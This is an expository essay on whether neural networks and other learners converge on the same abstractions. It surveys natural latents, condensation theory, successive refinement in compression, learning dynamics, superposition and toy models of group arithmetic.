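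Even a tight bound is an average over all possible outcomes, so two learners can satisfy it comfortably and still disagree about a particular coin. Most of Carol's 0.058 bits come from coins that are very nearly fair. If the coin is exactly fair, two learners with separate batches will disagree about the median roughly half the time, and knowing the bias doesn't help.

The bound also gets worse as the number of pieces grows. Treating 1,000 rolls of a loaded die as 1,000 separate pieces gives a poor guarantee, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls into two batches of 500. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* adds that 500 rolls must be enough for a reasonably precise estimate of the die's bias.

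*Daniel C's Shortform* points out that the entropy of the latent controls the trade-off between the two errors, because extra detail can only reduce the mediation error and increase the redundancy error. Carol's two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. Her median accounts for about 0.9 of these, leaving a mediation error of about 3 bits. The exact bias has no mediation error, but its redundancy error is large because no batch of flips can reveal its hundredth decimal place. The best compromise is the bias rounded to about the precision that one batch supports. For two learners with 100 flips each, this is slightly coarser than one decimal place, which fits the gap of 0.07 between their estimates.

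### Condensation

A natural latent is one variable, but a learner needs many concepts that build on one another. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) covers whole systems of latents. Abram Demski's introduction to the theory, *Condensation* (2025), compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook carries tags for the questions it helps answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to arrange the notebooks so that the clerk never fetches more text than necessary.

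Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools, and three more flips pick three words on that topic, each either "cat" or "dog" for animals and either "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Together, the flips contain four bits. Suppose each word is stored in its own notebook, at two bits per word. Answering a question about the first two words then requires reading four bits, although they contain only three, because both notebooks include the topic. It is better to put the topic in a separate notebook, tagged for all three words, and use one bit for each word. Every question then requires reading exactly as many bits as there are in the information it asks for, which Eisenstat calls perfect condensation. Tagging matters as much as content, because if the topic notebook lacks the tag for the first word, the question about the first two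 words requires four bits again.

Two perfect condensations of the same data must agree in a cumulative sense. For any set of questions, the notebooks tagged with at least those questions form a bundle. Each learner's bundle determines the other's, even if the learners divide the information differently among their notebooks.

The result for imperfect condensations, which Eisenstat calls the objectivity theorem, is looser than the one for natural latents. It bounds how much of a bundle in one system you would still lack if you knew a bundle in the other. You may make the second bundle somewhat larger to include information that has leaked into neighbouring notebooks. The bound is a sum of terms for the ways the two systems fall short of perfection, not a single constant like ε_med + 2ε_red, and whether it is small depends on the case.

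In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat sets out what follows when the condensations are "almost perfect". This means that there are not too many latents, that a large enough share of the observations a latent affects will reveal it, and that the latents have few unexplained dependencies. How closely two such systems must agree depends on how distinct their latents are:

- If both systems keep their latents well separated, meaning that different latents affect clearly different sets of observations, the latents match one to one.
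- If only one system does, each of its latents matches a group of latents in the other.
- If neither does, a small set of latents in one system still determines each latent in the other.

Eisenstat illustrates the weakest kind of agreement with a random walk, in which a walker steps left or right at random. Two learners each summarise the walk by noting the walker's position at some moments, but they choose different moments, so no note in one summary corresponds to a single note in the other. If the first learner notes the position at step 500 and the second notes it at steps 480 and 520, the average of the second learner's two positions predicts the first learner's with a typical error of about 3 steps. Without any notes, the typical error would be about 22 steps.

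It seems fair to call these two summaries approximately the same, but few-to-one agreement is too loose a general standard to test the discreteness claim. By that standard, a learner that tracks a gear's speed ω and temperature T agrees with one that tracks only the product ω·T and the ratio ω/T, since either pair determines the other.

Demski also notes that some data have no good condensation, not even an approximate one, so the theorem does not apply to them. It is unknown whether the theorem applies to trained networks. Kirchner scored several ways of extracting concepts from small language models but had not yet tested whether two high-scoring sets of concepts agree. He suggested testing this directly by running the same extraction method twice from different random starting points and comparing the results.

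### Nearly equal predictions, unlike representations

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that both learners make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Real learners' predictions are at best approximately the same, which may not be enough. Wentworth raised this problem in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (johnswentworth, 2024).

An extreme example shows how the guarantee can fail. Alice and Bob each make predictions about two random strings, both a million bits long. Alice is almost certain that the second string is a copy of the first, but leaves a one-in-a-million chance that they are unrelated. Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated, but leaves a one-in-a-million chance that the second is a copy. Their predictions are close by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average penalty, in bits, for using one set of predictions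 when the other is correct. Here it is about 20 bits, which is tiny for data this long. But Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit string, while Bob's is empty.

The example is less damaging than it seems, because a single look at the strings would resolve the disagreement. If they match, Bob will immediately abandon his view, and the two learners will then share a latent. The failure depends on a possibility that both learners have considered and neither has checked, so it matters less for learners with plenty of relevant data.

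Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, found a related problem in a family of models that includes ordinary image classifiers and language models like GPT-2. Such a model turns an input x into an embedding f(x), a list of M numbers. It also has a list g(y) of the same length for each possible answer y, such as an image label or the next word in a text, and it gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)).

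If two of these models give exactly the same probabilities, and their embeddings and answer lists spread across all M dimensions, then their embeddings are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. This mild condition requires more than M possible answers. GPT-2 easily meets that requirement, with about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

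The guarantee disappears when the probabilities are only nearly the same. Nielsen and colleagues proved that for any KL divergence above zero, however small, some pair of models is at least that close but has embeddings that no linear transformation can match. In one such pair, the first model gives every answer a vector of the same length ρ in its own direction, and the embeddings of each kind of input cluster around the vector for the correct answer. The second model shuffles which direction belongs to which answer and moves the clusters along with the vectors. Both models always give the correct answer the highest probability, and they differ only in which wrong answers are most probable. As ρ grows, the probability of every wrong answer shrinks towards zero and so does the KL divergence, but the embeddings stay where they were. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence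 from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a similarity score that would equal 1 for linearly related embeddings never rose above 0.001.

Two classifiers can therefore both get arbitrarily close to a perfect score on their training data and still have dissimilar embeddings. Partial learning can't explain this, since neither model is missing anything its training rewarded.

Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained the same network several times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They limited each embedding to two numbers so that they could plot the results. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had nearly equal losses on test pictures, 1.19 and 1.18, but a similarity score of only 0.55. This shows that equal performance does not guarantee similar embeddings.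 It is weaker evidence that networks with nearly equal predictions can have dissimilar embeddings, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, almost as large as the test loss. Placing ten classes in a plane also forces some to be neighbours whether or not they have anything in common.

To get a positive result, Nielsen and colleagues had to measure the distance between predictions differently. Their measure compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so it also reflects the odds between two very unlikely answers. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the embeddings. The bound therefore limits dissimilarity only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound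 to apply any limit. In a simpler artificial task, wider networks ended up closer together by this measure and had more similar embeddings, even where the bound was too weak to guarantee that similarity.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the shuffled models have the same concepts. Each embedding can be computed from the other by moving every cluster back to its place, and the definition of natural latents depends only on information, not on how a learner arranges it. This is a good reply to the theorem, but it makes convergence a weaker claim, because a scrambled copy of a concept then counts as identical to the original, however much work it takes to unscramble. The arrangement can also matter in practice to someone who hopes to find human concepts inside an AI system. If one model keeps all the vehicles together and another scatters them among the animals, then "vehicle" is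 one simple region in the first model and many scattered pieces in the second.

The reply also suggests a better test of whether two learners' predictions are equal, which is to compare them on difficult inputs as well as easy ones. For a picture of a truck, the relative odds a classifier gives to "ship" and "horse" hardly affect its score on clear photographs, but they would affect its guesses about blurred ones. Learners that agree on both kinds of input can differ less in how they arrange their concepts.

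### The level of description

Another way to stretch "approximately" is to describe both learners' concepts more coarsely. Estimates of 0.43 and 0.57 differ, but both learners might call the coin "roughly fair". If a defender of the hypothesis may choose the level of description after seeing the mismatch, they can make any two learners agree, since the coarsest level puts everything in one category.

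Once the pieces are fixed, the conditions for a natural latent limit how coarse or detailed a description can be. A single all-inclusive category is perfectly redundant but mediates nothing, and in Carol's case it would leave all 3.9 shared bits unexplained. A description is too detailed if it includes anything that no single piece can reveal, because it then fails redundancy.

How much two learners' abstractions can still differ depends on whether the world has a gap between its scales. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which, after some period, one part of the state has almost certainly not changed, while the rest has been scrambled beyond recognition. The gas in a sealed box is one example. Learners that draw the line at slightly different places in the gap will still learn the same concept.

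Without a gap, the line is harder to justify. Eisenstat gives the example of a tree and its branches. If the branches are much smaller than the tree, you can work out the tree's overall shape without looking at any particular branch, so "tree" and "branch" are clearly separate latents. If a branch makes up a good part of the tree, you may need to see it to know the tree's shape, and the two latents are no longer clearly separate. The Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each tend to align with their neighbours, is a more extreme case. Near a certain critical temperature, the aligned regions contain smaller islands, which contain smaller islands still, with no special size at which to stop. Physicists have several schemes for describing such a system coarsely, and Eisenstat regards it as an open question what his theorem implies about how two of these schemes are related.

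A deeper objection is that the way observations are divided into variables depends on the observer. Wentworth and Lorell assume that their two learners can agree on a division. According to Demski, Eisenstat avoids calling his starting variables "observable" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme on them.

Kirchner's experiments show how much the way a text is divided can matter. He treated each word position in a short passage as a separate piece. In the opening words of children's stories, he found a concept for "once upon a time there was a", which ties all the positions together. He found nothing useful in passages cut at random from web pages. He concluded only that web pages have no concepts tied to word positions in a random passage, and suggested that dividing the text into grammatical units might work better.

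Wentworth answers this objection by arguing that physics determines how to divide the system. Influences travel through space from one place to the next, so it makes sense to use patches of space and time as the pieces, rather than variables that mix five distant patches. This rules out many strange descriptions, but perhaps not enough. Physicists often describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's displacement from that centre, which is sensible even though each of these variables depends on particles throughout the cloud.

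Eisenstat prefers to think of concepts as intersubjective, meaning that learners can share them without there being one correct way to represent the world. Demski points out that the mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, because when a good condensation exists, the starting variables determine the right latents. The latents depend on the observer only through the choice of those variables. That dependence is a minor problem for two networks trained on the same photographs, since both receive the same grid of pixels. It is much more serious for a bat and a human, or a camera and a microphone, because the learners start with different variables and someone has to decide which parts of one learner's input correspond to which parts of the other's.

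## In theory, should a limited learner acquire part of what a better learner acquires?

The limited-learner explanation assumes that a learner with less capacity acquires some of the abstractions that a better learner acquires, and no others. Engineers who compress data have studied a similar assumption. On a slow connection, a website may send a blurred picture first and then sharpen it. This wastes no data if the best small file is also the beginning of the best large file. Otherwise, the site must send either a worse blurred picture or more data in total.

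### Successive refinement

Lossy compression means describing something in fewer bits than an exact copy needs and accepting some error. If X is the original and X̂ is the reconstruction, the smallest number of bits per item that keeps the average error at or below D is

R(D) = min I(X; X̂),

where I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits that X̂ carries about X, and the minimum runs over every way of producing X̂ that keeps within the permitted error.

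Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, asked when a sender can send a coarse description of X in R(D₁) bits, then add R(D₂) − R(D₁) bits to get a fine description as good as if it had been sent all at once. They proved that this is possible exactly when someone with the best fine description could produce the best coarse one without looking at X again. Two descriptions related in this way are nested.

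A small example illustrates nesting. Suppose a world contains equal numbers of objects of sizes 0, 1, 10 and 11. A learner can remember only an object's category, so it guesses the average size in that category, and its error is the square of the difference between the guess and the true size. With two categories, the best choice is {0, 1} and {10, 11}, for an average error of 0.25. With a third category, the learner can split either pair and reduce the average error to 0.125, so two equally good learners can end up with different categories.

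Both limited learners have acquired part of the four-category solution, and they would no longer differ if each had a fourth category. For now, each has more in common with the better learner than with the other limited one. The four categories determine everything that either limited learner knows about an object, but the first learner's category leaves undetermined, on average, half a bit of the 1.5 bits in the second's. The limited-learner explanation accounts well for this kind of divergence.

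But a small change in the measurements would break the tie. If the largest objects measured 11.2 instead of 11, splitting the upper pair would leave an error of 0.125, and splitting the lower pair would leave 0.18. Two learners that had each seen many objects should then both split the upper pair.

Now suppose that sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best two categories meet at 1/2, with an error of 1/48. The best three meet at 1/3 and 2/3, with an error of 1/108. The middle category straddles the old boundary at 1/2, so an object's category in the three-way split does not always determine its category in the two-way split. On average, a third of a bit of information about the two-way split is missing. A learner that kept the boundary at 1/2 and added one more would have 41% more error than the best three-category learner.

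Whether a limited learner holds part of what a better one holds therefore depends on the structure of the world. In the first world, the sizes come in tight pairs, so any sensible learner with two categories would keep each pair together. The second world has no gaps, so the best boundaries depend entirely on how many the learner can use.

Even in a world of discrete items, a defender of the hypothesis can expect a limited learner to hold a coarser version of what a complete learner knows, but not necessarily of what a slightly better learner knows. For example, if there are six equally common sizes, 0 to 5, the best two categories are {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, and the best three are {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. A learner who can tell all six sizes apart can work out both sets of categories. A learner who knows only the three categories can't always tell which of the two an item belongs to,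 because {2, 3} contains one size from each.

### How common is nesting?

Equitz and Cover found that the best descriptions are nested in large families of problems. These include describing symbols from any finite set, when the error is the proportion of wrong symbols, and describing Gaussian (bell-curve) quantities, when the error is the squared difference.

These results apply to long sequences of items described together. For a single Gaussian quantity, the best one-bit description records whether it is above or below average, and the best two-bit description refines that. But the best three-bit description does not refine the best two-bit one, so a sender has to know in advance whether two or three bits will be available. A learner that has to sort objects one at a time can't describe them together, so it is closer to the single-quantity case, where nesting can fail.

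Nesting can fail for long sequences too. In Equitz and Cover's counterexample, items take the values 1, 2 and 3, the middle value is rare (less than about 17% of items), and the error is the distance between the guess and the truth. With very few bits per item, an optimal learner often guesses 2, which is never off by more than 1. With more bits, an optimal learner distinguishes low from high and never guesses 2, so it has discarded something the weaker learner relied on. With enough bits for near-perfect accuracy, it has to guess 2 again for items whose value is 2.

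Clumps in the data do not guarantee nesting either. *Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff* (2015) gives symmetric mixtures of Gaussians as an example where nesting fails under squared error. Such mixtures can look like two separate clumps.

Whether a limited learner acquires part of what a better learner acquires (nesting) depends on how error is measured as well as on the data. Under logarithmic loss, a learner assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct one. Language models usually train on a loss of this kind. *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017) shows that, under this loss, the condition for nesting holds for every sequence of independent draws from a finite set.

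### Keeping only what is relevant

All these results assume that a learner is trying to reconstruct everything about X. An abstraction in Wentworth's sense keeps only what helps to predict something far away. The information bottleneck, a standard framework in information theory, covers this case. It looks for a summary T of X that carries as much information as possible about a relevant variable Y, within a limit λ on how much it retains about X:

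maximise I(Y; T) subject to I(X; T) ≤ λ.

Raising λ increases the learner's capacity without changing its goal or environment, so it is the most direct theoretical test of the limited-learner explanation.

Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, showed that the best summaries are nested in three cases: when X and Y are jointly Gaussian, when each has only two possible values, and when X completely determines Y. In other cases, they measured how much the coarse summary must contain about X that the fine one lacks. In their small numerical examples, this was typically about 10 to 100 times smaller than the total information processed. They also mention an earlier proof that ordinary compression under squared error is always nearly refinable.

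Approximate nesting is encouraging for the limited-learner explanation, but a better learner may still have to discard a few percent of what a weak learner knows. Charvin and colleagues compare this to teaching, where a simplified account can be best for beginners who will never go further, even if advanced students have to unlearn part of it.

Nesting can fail much more badly if the two learners have different goals. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) considers an X made of two independent parts, X₁ and X₂. If one learner predicts X₁ and the other predicts X₂, the best summary for each contains nothing about the other's part. Neither summary will include the other, however much capacity the learners have. Both are still parts of the complete X, so this is partial learning caused by a lack of incentive.

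### Too little training time

Information theory describes the best possible learner of a given size, but real networks reach their representations by gradual training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly how this happens in a deep linear network. Their network takes an item x, such as a canary, and predicts its properties by multiplying by two tables of weights in turn:

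ŷ = W₂W₁x.

A single table could compute the same function, but having two changes how the network learns.

The mathematics starts from a table of which items have which properties. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks this table into modes. Each mode is a contrast between items, such as animals against plants, together with the properties that go with it. Its strength s reflects how much of the table it explains. If training starts from very small weights, the network learns each mode separately, in a time of about

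t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε),

where τ sets the unit of time and ε is the mode's tiny initial strength in the network. A mode twice as strong therefore takes roughly half as long.

For example, suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The mode that all four share has a strength of 2.65, the contrast between animals and plants has a strength of 1.73, and the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of 1. If ε is one millionth, the formula gives times of about 5.6τ, 8.3τ and 13.8τ to learn modes of these three strengths almost perfectly, but most of the growth happens earlier. At 5.5τ, the contrast between animals and plants is at 99% of its strength, while the two finer contrasts are at 6%.

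A network that stops training at this point has a hidden layer that separates animals from plants but hardly separates a canary from a salmon. Its abstractions are nested in those of the finished network, as the limited-learner explanation requires. During training, however, the network's estimate that a salmon can fly rises from 0 towards 1/2 as it learns the shared mode and then the contrast between animals and plants, because one of the two animals flies. The estimate falls back to 0 only when the network learns to tell the two animals apart. So a weaker learner can have a subset of the better learner's concepts and still make errors that the better learner does not make.

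This result depends on having two layers. Each layer's weights grow in proportion to the other's, so a mode grows exponentially, and a modest difference in growth rate produces a long gap between one mode and the next. In Saxe and colleagues' single-layer network, every mode reaches the same fraction of its full strength at the same time, so stopping early leaves a weak version of every mode.

That contrast depends on the inputs varying equally in every direction. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) finds that when inputs vary more in some directions than in others, learning time is inversely proportional to strength in both deep and shallow models. The training objective also matters. In experiments in *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), weighting errors differently made a network learn all its modes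 at the same time.

A network does not have to learn broad categories first. Saxe and colleagues showed that if neighbouring categories at some level tend to have opposite properties, the contrast at that level can be the strongest, and the network then learns it before any broader one. This might help explain why people often find "bird" easier to learn than "animal" or "robin".

Partial learning can't explain every difference between these networks, just as it can't explain the difference between the shuffled classifiers described earlier. Saxe and colleagues proved that if two networks solve the same task with the smallest possible weights, the similarities between items must be the same in both networks' representations. Training from small random weights comes close to this solution. But networks that start from large random weights can learn exactly the same predictions with different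 similarities between items.

### Too little data

More training does not help if the data are too noisy to reveal a category. Saxe and colleagues calculated when this happens for a category of K_o items that tend to share K_f properties, in a world of N_o items and N_f properties. Learning depends on a single number,

C = SNR · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f),

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is larger when the properties are much more common inside the category than outside. If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all.

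With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items sharing 40 properties has C ≈ 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 items sharing 30 properties has C ≈ 0.71, so the network cannot detect it. Kosoy asked for this kind of advance calculation.

Concepts that build on one another need a different model. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates artificial data in layers. A picture of a person is layered in a similar way, since it contains a face, the face contains eyes and a mouth, and these consist of edges. The model has n_c classes and L layers of rules. At each layer, a feature can appear in m interchangeable forms, or synonyms, each made of s smaller features. The network receives only the smallest features as input and must predict the class.

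The number of training examples that a deep network needs is roughly

P* ≈ n_c · m^L.

The reason is statistical. A network can recognise two small groups of features as synonyms because both occur equally often with each class. But each layer of rules weakens the connection between a small group and the class. With v distinct features at each level, the signal has a relative size of about √(mv/m^L), while the noise from having only P examples is about √(n_c·m·v/P). Signal and noise are equal when P = n_c·m^L.

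With eight classes, eight synonyms, three layers and groups of two, P* is 4,096 and there are about 16.8 million possible examples. In simpler tasks of the same kind, a network with only two layers of weights needed a substantial fraction of all possible examples, which would be millions here.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that their classifiers learned the synonyms at every level of the hierarchy at about the same training-set size. A classifier trained on far fewer examples has learned almost none of the hierarchy, rather than just its lower levels, and whatever it uses to fit those examples need not resemble what a better-trained network uses.

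Predicting text has a different effect. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, used the same kind of hierarchy to generate sequences of symbols and trained networks to predict the last symbol. Nearby symbols are strongly related and distant ones only weakly, so a network can detect the closest relationships with little data. The number of examples needed for level ℓ is

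P_ℓ = v · m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1)).

With 32 symbols, eight synonyms and groups of two, the three thresholds are about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples. Each level requires 64 times as much data as the one before. The networks' errors fell in steps at roughly the predicted thresholds, and tests of their internal layers showed deeper levels of the hierarchy appearing one after another. A data-limited network of this kind therefore learns part of what a better one learns.

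Real text has no such neat levels, but Cagnetta and Wyart found a similar relationship in Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles between the amount of training data and the distance over which a network could use context. For Shakespeare, this distance grew roughly as the number of examples to the power 1/2.8, so doubling it took about seven times as much data.

A shortage of data therefore leaves a different gap than a shortage of training time. A linear network that stops training early usually lacks fine distinctions between items. A text predictor trained on too few examples has the small local patterns but lacks the larger structures they belong to. If a defender of the hypothesis attributes a divergence to partial learning, it is reasonable to ask which resource was lacking and whether the missing concepts are the ones we would expect from that shortage.

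### Too little room

A network can have plenty of data and training and still have too little capacity. Simple word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, and the length of the list limits how much information the embedding can keep. Nava and Wyart (2026) studied how this limit affects a hierarchy such as organism, animal, bird in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*.

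They assumed that words closer together in the hierarchy appear near each other more often, and confirmed this in real text. For a regular branching hierarchy, they proved that all the words share the strongest mode, and that the next strongest modes capture the broadest split, then the splits within each branch, and so on. An embedding with d dimensions keeps the d strongest modes, so a smaller embedding is nested in a larger one as long as no two modes near the cut-off are equally strong.

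Ties cause more trouble here than they did with the four sizes. Suppose the embedding has room for three modes, and the split between birds and fish is exactly as strong as the one between flowers and trees. The third dimension can hold either split, or any mixture of the two, without loss of accuracy, so two learners could learn different mixtures. Random variation in real text breaks exact ties, but it also mixes modes that are nearly tied. A fourth dimension would give both learners the same information.

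The gear example from the start of the discussion has the same problem. If log ω and log T vary independently and by equal amounts, a linear learner with room for one number does equally well keeping either of them or any weighted sum of the two. If they are positively correlated, as they might be because fast gears run hot, their sum is the best single number to keep, so a limited linear learner should acquire the sum. With a correlation of 0.5 and a variance of 1 each, keeping the sum leaves a squared error of 0.5, while keeping only log ω leaves 0.75. A better learner with room for both numbers could compute the sum, so the weaker learner's representation is nested in the better one's. But the weaker learner has not learned a subset of the separate concepts, so nesting alone is not enough to support the discreteness claim.

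Nava and Wyart found the predicted order of modes in word embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model from Google. Both had 2,048 dimensions, so the tests did not show which modes smaller models drop.

Networks that are not linear have another option, which is to pack several features into the same space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

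x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature had an importance, which determined how heavily errors in it counted, and a sparsity, the proportion of inputs in which it was absent.

Without a ReLU, a network with five dimensions kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A smaller linear network would therefore keep a subset of what a larger one keeps. With a ReLU, the network did the same when features were nearly always present. As features became rarer, it began to store more of them than it had dimensions, which is called superposition.

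The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can either keep the first feature and drop the second, or store both in the single number h = x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is present, the network can recover it perfectly from h, which is positive for the first feature and negative for the second. The method fails only when both features are present and partly cancel out.

Which option is better therefore depends on how often the features occur. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and that its value when present is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For equally important features, dropping one gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4, while the simplest form of packing gives p²/3. Packing has the lower error when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 0.05, its error is about 19 times smaller. If the second feature is only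 a tenth as important as the first, packing is better only when p is below about 16%, so the features to drop are those that are both unimportant and common.

Elhage and colleagues found that the change from one arrangement to another was abrupt, both in their calculations and in trained networks. This fits the discreteness claim better than the linear case does. When features are always present, nothing distinguishes the true features from mixtures of them, and networks use arbitrary directions. Sparsity favors representing the features separately. Real data may well be sparse, since most kinds of object are absent from most scenes, although Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how much of their toy model carries over to real networks.

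Superposition also makes the limited-learner explanation harder to test. The stored variable x₁ − x₂ looks like a blended feature, but the network can usually recover both x₁ and x₂ from it. A network that seems to have unfamiliar concepts may only be storing familiar ones in superposition.

Which features share a dimension can also be arbitrary. Suppose two networks each store four equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions. One pairs the first feature with the second and the third with the fourth, while the other pairs the first with the third and the second with the fourth. Both networks perfectly recover any feature shown on its own. But the similarity score defined earlier is only 0.5 between them on those four single-feature inputs. Each network scores 0.82 against a wider one that gives every feature its own dimension. To find out whether the narrow networks lack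 anything, an experimenter first has to separate their features, for example with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for this purpose.

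## Do weaker networks in fact hold part of what stronger ones hold?

To find out what a weaker network has learned, and not only that it differs from a stronger one, an experimenter needs a list of what it could have learned. Such a list exists for some small mathematical tasks, because mathematicians had already worked out their basic components, but not for photographs or text.

### Shuffling cards

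There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards in a row, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Mathematicians call a set of reversible operations that combine like this a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to predict the result of combining any two members of a group. They studied seven groups, including the rearrangements of five cards and of six.

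The basic components here are ways of turning each rearrangement into a matrix (a square table of numbers), so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Those that can't be split into simpler ones are the group's irreducible representations, or irreps ("representation" has a different meaning here than in a network's internal representations). The rearrangements of five cards have six irreps, not counting a trivial one that turns every rearrangement into the number 1. The simplest of the six, the sign, is +1 for a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number, so it only narrows the answer to 60 candidates. The standard irrep uses 4-by-4 matrices and identifies the answer completely.

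According to Chughtai and colleagues, a trained network combines a and b by looking up their matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplying them to get ρ(ab). It then gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The correct answer always gets the highest score, although with the sign alone 59 wrong answers tie with it. A network can use one irrep or add the scores from several.

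The network examined most closely used only two irreducible representations, the sign and the standard. These accounted for about 85% of the variation in its output scores, and deleting the rest did not increase its errors.

Networks of the same design, trained from 50 random starts, learned different sets of irreps. Most learned two, typically the sign and the standard one, but some learned more. Three others appeared less often, and the largest, with 6-by-6 matrices, never appeared. The sign consistently came first, but the rest did not follow in strict order of size. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned fewer irreps than simpler networks despite having more parameters, so a bigger network does not necessarily hold more concepts.

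Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks share a family of solutions but choose somewhat arbitrarily within it. Even the family is open to dispute, because Stander and colleagues later found that networks trained on the same kind of task worked with cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that send the first card to the third place. The two descriptions are closer than they sound, because the standard irrep also records where each card goes. But researchers can disagree about the right list of concepts even for five cards, and they will find it much harder to agree on one for photographs.

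### Clocks and pizzas

Adding hours on a clock face, where six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, is also a group operation. For a clock with n hours, the irreps are frequencies. At frequency f, the number a sits on a circle at the angle 2πfa/n. Frequency 1 puts the numbers in their usual order, and other frequencies reorder them in regular steps. A clock with 59 hours, which several experiments use, has 29 distinct frequencies.

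Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two ways in which networks use these circles. In the "clock" algorithm, a network adds the angles of a and b and reads off the answer. In the "pizza" algorithm, it averages the two points and finds which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. Averaging is simpler but has a weakness. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both midpoints lie at the centre, although the sums are different. The two algorithms give a candidate answer c the scores

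clock: cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

pizza: |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n),

and the extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle.

Networks get around this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it answered 33% of questions correctly. It answered 91% correctly with three circles and 100% with six.

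The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input contributes in a transformer. Networks tended to learn clocks when attention was strong and pizzas when it was weak, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn clocks. Both types reached 100% accuracy. Only about a third of the one-layer networks had circles clean enough to classify this way, and some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

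Networks trained on the same modular addition task and data seemed to use two different methods, which looked like a serious counterexample to convergence. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that one scheme covers both. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to answers in one arc of one circle. Each arc contains many possible answers, but only one answer lies where arcs from several circles overlap.

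Few circles are enough. McCracken and colleagues proved that m frequencies chosen at random will separate the right answer from every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the top score, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

An even chance of a 10% margin requires four frequencies for a clock with 59 hours and only eight for one with 5,900 hours. The number of frequencies also grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of hours in the experiments.

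A scheme this general risks covering different methods only because it leaves out the details that distinguish them. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem by measuring the shapes that groups of neurons form. They found nearly the same disc in the first layers of a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. The two designs were also almost indistinguishable in hundreds of newly trained networks. Neurons in clock networks even responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of a pizza network.

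A third design did differ. When a network receives a and b side by side instead of added or averaged, its first layer forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the two positions separate:

(cos α, sin α, cos β, sin β).

Here α and β are the angles of a and b. The disc keeps only the sums,

(cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β),

so anyone who has the torus can compute the disc. With an odd number of hours, the disc still determines which two numbers went in but not which came first. Since a + b equals b + a, the disc network is missing nothing it needs. This is a clear case of one learner holding part of what another holds, but the one with less is just as good at the task.

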